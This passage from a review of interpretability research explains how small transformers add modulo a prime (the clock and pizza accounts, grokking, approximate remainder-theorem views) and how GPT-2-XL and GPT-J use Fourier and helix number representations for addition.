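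Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to interference. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping directions, and on long, unfamiliar routes the signal for the true position weakens until the signal for another intersection can exceed it. Many of these mix-ups don't cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors, much like the Othello boards that the network groups together. Strengthening the signal for the true position after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

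## The clock and pizza accounts of modular addition

Nobody has yet found a short algorithm that explains Llama-3-8B's heuristic neurons or how Othello-GPT tracks ownership. Researchers have had more success with much smaller networks trained only on modular addition, in which sums wrap round, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, concluded that such networks add numbers by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock. They found that closely related networks often average two points instead, a method they called the pizza.

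### A network trained only on sums

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each prompt has three tokens, such as "57", "80" and "=", and the network gives its answer at the last one. The number tokens are arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

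The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still did badly on unseen pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had named this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". In their most striking example, division modulo 97, a network answered its training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on new ones. They also noticed circles in the weights of networks trained on modular addition, but didn't work out what the circles were for.

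### Adding angles

On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. Wrapping around needs no extra step because a full turn leads back to the same point.

A network can store a point on a circle as two coordinates. For addition modulo p, the number a becomes

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

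The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. At frequency 1 they are neighbours, but at frequency 5 on a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 150° and 2 is at 300°.

Two standard identities give the coordinates of the summed angle:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The point for 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and the point for 6 is (−1, 0). The identities turn these into (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer c:

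logit(c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

For any given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so the last layer can do this with fixed weights. The score is highest when c equals a + b. For 8 + 6, the answer, 2, has a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 have scores of 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, has a score of −1.

With 113 possible answers, one circle separates some of them poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over both circles is 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is too high by 16 still scores well at both frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. The network therefore adds up cosines from several circles, and only the right answer scores high on all of them, much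 as 158 scored highest in the earlier example because it fit every rule.

The identities require the network to multiply a quantity from a by a quantity from b. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight, and both can depend on the inputs. In two of the four heads, the weight on a is close to ½ + γ(cos wa − cos wb), apart from a shift in the angles, and b gets the remaining weight. If such a head copies the cosine of each number, its output is

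½(cos wa + cos wb) + γ(cos wa − cos wb)²

Expanding the square gives a term in cos wa · cos wb, one of the products in the identities. These two heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the MLP layer must do most of the multiplying for the other frequencies. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, point out that the original study described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons turn one into the other.

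### Evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues began with the embeddings, the vectors that represent the number tokens. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embeddings, and the rest of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, accounted for almost all of the weights that connect neurons to logits. Along each direction, cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined activity. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million logits.

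The team then tested whether the network depends on these signals. They measured its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, averaged over problems. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss, so the rest of the activity was mostly noise. Individual neurons also fitted the account fairly well. For 433 of the 512, a formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation, and replacing their activity with the formula's values raised the loss by 3%.

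This is stronger evidence than researchers have for the labels on heuristic neurons, because one short formula predicts the scores of right and wrong answers on every problem. The formula also holds for four more networks trained from different random starting weights, which used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Every network that trained with weight decay and went on to generalise used some version of the method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that networks trained on addition modulo 31 also rely on a small set of frequencies.

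### From memorised pairs to the clock

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them throughout training. At each stage they removed those frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should disrupt answers computed by the clock but leave memorised answers mostly intact, because memorised answers don't depend on a handful of frequencies.

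Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it lost its memorised answers. The clock was therefore largely in place before performance on unseen pairs improved. Nikankin and colleagues found no such switch from one method to another during the training of Pythia-6.9B.

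Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the clock does, so once both methods work, weight decay favours the clock. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues deliberately left it out of their division example and the network still grokked. The amount of data also matters, since networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised straight away.

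Later work has confirmed that a network can learn a good deal while its training loss stays nearly flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks whose accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. It is less clear why networks learn circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier explanations assume that frequencies are the right way to describe the weights, when they should derive this from the data.

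### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when attention can't multiply by training networks on addition modulo 59 and fixing the attention weights in some of them at a constant value. The attention layer in those networks could only add the two embeddings. Those networks still arranged the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly.

Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives the point midway between them. Another pair of standard identities shows where it lies:

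midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets points in the direction of half the summed angle. The multiplier cos(w(a−b)/2) depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to 1 when the two points are neighbours and close to 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle.

To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Both equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°. Absolute values are easy for these neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, so two neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

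|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b)

(|x+y| − |x−y|) / √2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin w(a+b)

Both coordinates of the midpoint contain the multiplier cos(w(a−b)/2), so its absolute value remains as a common factor. Scoring the answers as before gives

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

This is the clock's formula multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. When cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from the half-sum direction. This doesn't affect the answer, because doubling the angle turns the extra 180° into a full turn.

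For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the angle for 2. The two absolute-value formulas give the point (0.32, 0.61), which is at about 63°, so 2 still gets the highest score.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The area closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, like those of a pizza, which gives the account its name. The network has to determine which pair of slices the midpoint is in.

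### Where a single pizza fails

The method fails for 9 + 3. On the clock face, 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 240° + 180° = 420°, or 60°, which is 2 | Midpoint at 210°, doubled to 60°, which is 2 |
| 9 + 3 | 270° + 90° = 360°, or 0°, which is 12 | Midpoint at the centre, so every answer scores 0 |

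The pairs 8 and 2, and 7 and 1, also have their midpoints at the centre, although their sums are 10 and 8. Averaging gives these pairs the same point, so no later step can distinguish them.

With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| can then fall to 0.03, so even a little noise can produce a wrong answer. Other frequencies solve this problem because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually in different positions on another. The main pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied uses frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 30 + 4, the factor is 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so those two circles can supply the answer. Using several frequencies therefore helps a pizza network both to separate the right answer from wrong ones, as in the clock, and to handle pairs that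 a single frequency can't.

To test this, the team kept only one circle of the embeddings at a time. With only the first circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy on a single circle did not vary with a − b.

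### Two tests for telling them apart

Both methods can answer every sum correctly, so researchers need internal evidence to tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues devised two measures, each based on a difference between the formulas.

One measure, gradient symmetry, compares how small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to each embedding, with a maximum of 1. The pizza's logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so changing a's embedding has the same effect as changing b's. The clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing a's depends on b's, and vice versa. Gradient symmetry was 0.99 for the main constant-attention network and 0.33 for the main ordinary one.

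The other measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b:

q = (average spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread over all pairs)

In the pizza algorithm, input pairs with the same difference a−b share the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so their logits are nearly the same and q is close to 0. The constant-attention network had a q of 0.17, and the ordinary one had 0.85. When q and gradient symmetry disagree, Zhong and colleagues use a low q to identify a pizza and symmetric gradients to rule out a clock.

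They also fitted both formulas to the logits that the constant-attention network produced from single circles. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

### The shift from pizza to clock

Zhong and colleagues next trained many networks between the two designs. They mixed the learned attention pattern with a constant one:

attention used = α × learned pattern + (1 − α) × constant pattern

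At low values of α, networks with circular embeddings mostly used the pizza, and at high values they mostly used the clock, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks the change came at a higher α. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than the attention weights, which remain single numbers. After several attempts, they found a very wide network with full attention that used the pizza, so the type of network affects which method it learns but doesn't determine it. Some networks near the boundary may also be hybrids that use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

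The clock and the pizza don't cover everything that networks learn. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the study did not determine how these networks add. The test is strict, so some networks that failed it may still be using imperfect circles.

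The two measures are also less decisive than they first appeared. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, applied them to many new networks and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. That alone is a weak objection, because a network with ordinary attention can learn the pizza algorithm. A stronger objection comes from the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a typical clock. The inputs to its neurons formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network, whereas the clock account predicts points on the rim, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also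 argues. Some overlap is expected, because the formula for attention heads includes the term ½(cos wa + cos wb), which is a coordinate of the midpoint.

### Several imperfect copies at once

A single circle from the pizza network is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, since it gets about a third of the sums right and fails on predictable pairs. The network becomes accurate by combining several circles, which Zhong and colleagues describe as an ensemble of imperfect copies. The copies differ only in frequency, so one short formula describes them all.

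Some copies seem to specialise in another copy's weak points. In the main pizza network, each of the three circles had a companion at twice its frequency. Doubling the frequency puts numbers that were nearly opposite almost on top of each other. The companion contributes

−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c)

where w belongs to the original circle. For opposite numbers, w(a−b) is 180° and −cos w(a−b) equals 1, so the companion supports the right answer most strongly exactly where the original gives no support. Removing the companions from the finished network lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Early in the training of a similar network, removing one companion had cost more, with accuracy falling from 99.7% to 97.9%.

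Yip and colleagues found the same term by a different route, and showed that it can make a pizza network's logits resemble a clock's. They trained 151 constant-attention networks, most of which used three to five main frequencies, and examined one in detail. Its complete logits fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86, because most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This signal adds support for the right answer when the two numbers are far apart and takes some away when they are close together, which largely cancels the dependence on a − b. When the researchers considered only the part of the neurons' output that computes absolute values, the pizza formula fitted better, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.85. A test based on the logits alone may therefore misidentify a network that uses the pizza in its main circles.

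The training method affects how many copies a network has. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. These networks used five to nine frequencies, compared with two to five in networks trained with weight decay. The researchers suggest that a network needs some redundancy if it keeps losing neurons at random.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 512-neuron network with no attention layer, trained on addition modulo 23. Almost every neuron learned a single frequency. A neuron that responded most strongly to midpoints at a certain angle raised the scores of answers at twice that angle, so each neuron carried out a crude version of the pizza algorithm's doubling step. One neuron's output is too noisy to identify an answer. But the neurons sharing a frequency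 had preferred angles spread almost evenly round the circle, and He and colleagues proved that this arrangement cancels much of the noise when their outputs are added. Which frequency a neuron learns depends largely on its random starting weights, because the frequencies compete during training and one that starts strong and well aligned grows fastest.

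## Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

For the pizza to work, the MLP layer has to double the angle of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues showed that a few absolute values can do this approximately, but the circuits they saw in trained networks were more complicated. They confirmed that the layer doubles the angle by running every input through it and checking the outputs, but this didn't show how it does so. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so in December 2024. Their explanation also bears on the dispute over whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, as other researchers have since argued.

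### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

Yip and colleagues analysed a network that adds modulo 59, with 512 neurons and four main frequencies. Most of its neurons work like those in the network of He and colleagues. Each has one main frequency and a preferred angle, and boosts answers at twice that angle. At frequency 12, for example, this relation holds with an R² above 0.99. A neuron fires when the midpoint lies within 90° of its preferred angle, and more strongly the closer the midpoint is.

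Doubling an angle requires adding the outputs of many neurons, because any one neuron's output always favours the same answers. For example, an invented layer might have 12 neurons with preferred angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on. If its input is 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 210°.

| Preferred angle | Activity, relative to the strongest neuron | Angle of the answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
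| 210° | 1 | 60° |
| 180° and 240° | 0.87 each | 0° and 120° |
| 150° and 270° | 0.5 each | 300° and 180° |
| The other seven | 0 | No effect |

The two neurons in each pair pull equally far to either side of 60°, so the total points at exactly 60°, the position of 2. The contributions add up to 1.37 in that direction.

With infinitely many neurons, one for every preferred angle, the sum becomes an integral with an exact solution:

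∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c), with φ running from −π to π

ReLU, the neurons' response function, turns negative inputs into zero. The phase φ sets a neuron's preferred angle. The first factor is the neuron's activity, leaving out the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is its support for answer c. The right-hand side is the clock's score for c. Multiplying it by that distance, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, gives the pizza's score.

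A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the invented layer, the rectangles are 30° wide, or 0.52 radians, and the estimate for the right answer is 1.37 × 0.52 = 0.72, compared with an exact value of 0.67. The preferred angles in the real network are much closer together, about 3° apart on average at frequency 12.

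When Yip and colleagues tried every input, the layer's output differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the weights alone to prove an upper limit on the error, based on the curve's maximum rate of change between one neuron's angle and the next. This limit ranges from 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any limit under 100% is evidence that the integral describes something real in the weights, but these limits are loose because the proof assumes the largest possible error between neighbouring angles. In practice, an overestimate in one place partly cancels an underestimate beside it.

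The mechanism is common in other networks, though not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the main frequencies. The preferred angles passed the researchers' test for even spacing in only 54 of the 100.

He and colleagues tested whether the exact shape of the neurons' response matters. They trained a network with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. This is because ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x parts cancel when the neurons' angles are spread evenly. The function must therefore have a part that treats x and −x alike, and many such functions work.

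### Remainders, exact and approximate

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, argues that clocks, pizzas and attention-free networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, the result behind addition by remainders.

The exact theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors with no shared divisor above 1, such as 3 and 4 for the 12-hour clock. To add 8 and 6, we add their remainders after division by 3 (2 + 0 = 2) and by 4 (0 + 2 = 2). The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so it is the answer.

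Mathematicians call such sets cosets. A circle produces them when its frequency divides the modulus. At frequency 4 on the 12-hour clock, consecutive numbers are 120° apart, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 share one point, and a neuron that reads only that circle responds identically to all four. At frequency 3, the numbers 2, 6 and 10 share a point.

A prime modulus has no such frequencies, but something close to a coset survives. Modulo 66 at frequency 11, adding 6 leads back to exactly the same point. Modulo 67, adding 6 falls short of a full set of turns by about 5°, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 are near one another without coinciding. McCracken and colleagues call a group of this kind an approximate coset. For a frequency f that shares no factor with the modulus n, they define a step size d, the number for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 after division by n. An approximate coset around c is then

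{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

The main pizza network of Zhong and colleagues used frequency 17 modulo 59. Its step size is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. One approximate coset around 20 is therefore 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34.

The step size also gives a way to compare neurons. Plotted over the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, a neuron with frequency 17 has a jagged pattern with many peaks. Plotted in the order 0, 7, 14, 21, the same values form one smooth wave. After this remapping, neurons from a pizza, a clock and a plain MLP look alike. McCracken and colleagues call them simple neurons, and the input to each one has the form

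cos(wa + φₐ) + cos(wb + φᵦ)

where φₐ and φᵦ are the neuron's phases for the two numbers. The neurons that share a frequency form a cluster, and each cluster plays the part of one remainder. It favours a group of answers that are close together on its circle. The final layer adds up the clusters' scores, and the right answer is the one that all of them favour.

The formula fits well across many training settings. MLPs with one to four layers still got every answer right after every neuron was replaced with its fitted waves. In transformers, this worked only for the first MLP layer after attention. Fitting neurons in later layers also required a term in cos w(a+b), which is the output of the clock's multiplication.

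### How many circles a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random and that each circle contributes cos w(a+b−c) to the score of answer c. If

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm. With a modulus of 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.5. With a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n, as does the largest number of factors that the exact theorem could use.

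When the researchers trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically. The theorem leaves out the pizza's dependence on a − b, though, so it doesn't cover the extra circles a pizza may need for pairs on opposite sides of one circle. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings are also an exception, because they learn about n/2 frequencies. The network that He and colleagues studied is of this type and used all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. Adding a layer or trained embeddings reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

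They had first expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever the modulus allowed it. Networks trained modulo 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't divide 66. The neurons with frequencies that divide 66 behaved much like the rest.

The name "approximate Chinese remainder theorem" suggests a more precise method than the definitions require. Knowing a remainder after division by 3 rules out two thirds of the candidates, but a simple neuron is active for about half of all pairs, whatever its frequency. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on its size, so any neuron that follows a single wave will fire on approximate cosets. The informative findings are that trained neurons take this form and that a few frequencies suffice.

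*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on this task need not learn a single frequency. This is a narrow objection to an account of large networks, because McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies fade as layers get wider. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) extend the account to a related task in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, and report that networks learn a multidimensional version of the theorem.

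### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use geometry to argue that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. They start from simple neurons and work out what shape the inputs to a cluster can form across all pairs of numbers. If each neuron has the same phase for a and b, only the sum of the two points on the circle matters, and the inputs fill a disc, as the pizza account predicts. If the two phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which a and b have separate angles. Neither case produces only the rim of the disc, which is the shape the clock account predicts.

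To see which shapes occur, they trained 703 networks of each of four types. Two of the types, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, had no attention. MLP-Add receives the sum of the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat receives them side by side. The last column of the table refers to gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance, the two measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to distinguish pizzas from clocks.

| Network | How the two numbers reach the neurons | Shape of the neurons' inputs | Result on the two measures |
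|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | Added together | Disc | Pizza end |
| Constant attention | Averaged | Mostly a disc | Nearer the pizza end |
| Learnable attention | Mixed by attention weights | Mostly a disc | Wide range in between |
| MLP-Concat | Side by side, with separate weights | Torus | Clock end |

For every neuron, the researchers recorded which pair of numbers activated it most. If the phases are equal, that pair lies where a = b. They compared the distributions of these pairs between networks, using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The statistic was 0.03 between the two attention types and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and MLP-Concat. They also counted holes in the shapes to distinguish a disc (no holes) from a circle (one loop) and a torus (two loops). Both attention types mostly had discs in the first layer and moved towards a circle in later layers and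 in the logits.

MLP-Concat, in the last row of the table, has no attention and no separate step that multiplies a's coordinates by b's, yet it scores like a clock on both measures. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* helps explain why. It proves that the probability that a layer of ReLU neurons with independent random phases gives the right answer approaches 1 as the layer widens. Because every combination of phases is equally likely, the average logit does not depend on how far apart a and b are, and is proportional to cos w(a+b−c), the clock's formula. A network can therefore produce a clock's logits without following the clock's steps. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two measures actually detect whether a neuron's two phases differ.

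Their theorem does not rule out the clock on its own, because it assumes that a neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which already excludes products of the two. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well trained networks fit that assumption, and they fit it well but not completely. With learnable attention, some first-layer neurons also contain the second-order term that multiplication produces, and the researchers describe attention as a weak non-linear layer.

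The disc is also stronger evidence against Zhong and colleagues' version of the clock, in which attention does the multiplication, than against Nanda and colleagues' version. Nanda and colleagues found the multiplication in attention for only two of five frequencies and attributed the rest to the MLP layer, whose inputs could well form a disc.

The same study contains the best evidence that networks with the two attention types differ as groups. The statistic between them was 0.78 on gradient symmetry, which the study's table labels a very strong difference, and 0.21 on distance irrelevance.

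### Which differences count

People on the two sides of this dispute use different standards for when two algorithms are the same. McCracken and colleagues compare an abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method that explores a network of points by visiting the nearest ones first. A program that does this is breadth-first search whether it is written with a linked list or a queue. By this standard, clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm if both place numbers on a few circles and choose the answer that all the circles support.

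Zhong and colleagues use a standard based on outputs. They proved that any combination of single waves in a and b that stays the same when a and b are swapped must contain the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). They therefore define the pizza by this pattern in the logits, whatever circuit produces it. By this standard, the network that Yip and colleagues dissected would count as a clock, even though it averages two points and doubles the angle.

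A little algebra supports the case for one algorithm. Since the network of He and colleagues works just as well with squares, one can replace the pizza's absolute values with squares. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

x² − y² = ½ cos w(a+b) + ¼ cos 2wa + ¼ cos 2wb

The first term is the clock's result. Squaring a sum produces the product of its parts as well as the square of each part, so a pizza multiplies a's coordinates by b's and also multiplies each number's coordinates by themselves. On this view, whether the product comes from attention or the neurons and whether the network uses an absolute value or a square are implementation details. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues add, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, that networks with either type of attention have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like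 terms in later layers and the logits.

The case for two algorithms rests on the other two terms, which raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b, even though these are usually wrong. He and colleagues proved that these terms survive even when a network with squared responses uses every frequency and has perfectly balanced neurons. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, such a network gives its highest score to 14 but also produces peaks half as high at 16 and 12, which the clock's formula does not. The two procedures also fail differently when researchers leave them only one circle, because only the pizza's accuracy then depends on a − b. Predicting a network's mistakes therefore requires knowing which procedure it uses.

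In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) formally define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To apply this definition, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then test whether the internal vectors of one network's variants are closer to that network's vectors than to the other's. The test gives a score from 0 to 1.

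Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Similarity scores were high between variants of the same design, averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. Algorithms can therefore be more or less similar, and Sun and Toneva argue that "the same algorithm" has no sensible definition until one chooses a level of detail. Their experiments did not include modular addition.

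The use of attention seems the least important of the three differences between the clock and the pizza, because MLP-Concat reaches the clock's formula without it. The form of the non-linearity matters little as long as it treats x and −x partly alike. The dependence on a − b matters more, because it affects which sums are difficult for a network. This dependence is strong when the phases are equal and absent when they are independent, though companion circles can also offset it. Networks with learnable attention are spread out between these extremes. The clock and the pizza therefore look more like two ends of a range than two separate kinds of network.

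The algebra suggests that a network's mistakes could indicate where it falls on that range. If researchers add noise to the weights, a network near the pizza end should give 2a or 2b as a wrong answer unusually often, at least where companion circles don't cancel those terms. A network with independent phases should give those answers no more often than other wrong ones.

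## The helix account of addition in language models

The clock and the pizza describe small networks that only add numbers on a cycle. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that pre-trained language models also put numbers on circles, and that the circles help them add, even though ordinary sums don't wrap round and so don't obviously need circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) went further in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, arguing that a language model stores each number as a helix and adds two numbers with the clock algorithm.

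### Waves in the scores of GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, on sums of two numbers up to 260 in five wordings. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of unseen problems right. Their main example is "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108. When they applied the logit lens to the test problems, the top answer in layers 20 to 30 was usually wrong, but often within 10 of the right one.

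The researchers next measured how much each attention and MLP layer adds to the scores of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Others raised the scores of numbers across the whole range that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. For example, MLP layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and attention layer 40 raised those of numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 or 10.

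A Fourier transform makes such patterns easy to measure by splitting a list of values into waves, each of which repeats after a fixed interval called its period. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit. A spectrum plots the strength of every wave, and unusually strong waves appear as spikes. Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with some strong waves with long periods in the MLP layers. A sine and a cosine wave of the same period together give a number's position on a circle, and researchers call this pair a Fourier feature.

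Long waves can give only the rough size of the answer. When the team kept just the wave of period 520, the model was wrong 97% of the time, but its answers clustered around the right one. With just the wave of period 2, it got "odd or even" right 99.6% of the time. They then removed either the long waves or the short ones from different parts of the model and measured its accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
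|---|---|---|---|
| Long (period above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (period of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore supply most of the information about size, and attention supplies more of the information about the last digit. The errors fit this reading: the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 when the MLP layers lost their long waves, and it was off by less than 6 when attention lost its short waves. But the MLP layers can partly make up for what attention loses, since removing the short waves from both parts did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

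The circles came from pre-training on ordinary text. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no spikes, and its wrong answers were off by 1 or 2. The much smaller GPT-2, trained the same way, reached 54%. When they gave the smaller model the number embeddings of a pre-trained model and kept those fixed, it reached 100% from all five random starting points.

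Zhou and colleagues also examined errors in models they had not fine-tuned. In GPT-J, 93% of the errors were multiples of 10, and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all of them were. The researchers suggest that these two closed models use Fourier features too. The error pattern is weak evidence for this, because any method that works out the last digit separately from the size of the answer will make such errors, as will a pupil who forgets a carry.

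### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction in the prompt, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Their detailed analysis covers GPT-J, whose neurons are simpler than Llama's.

In GPT-J, the spectrum of the number vectors has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The vectors also move steadily in one direction as the number grows from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula for the residual stream at the position of a number a:

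helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

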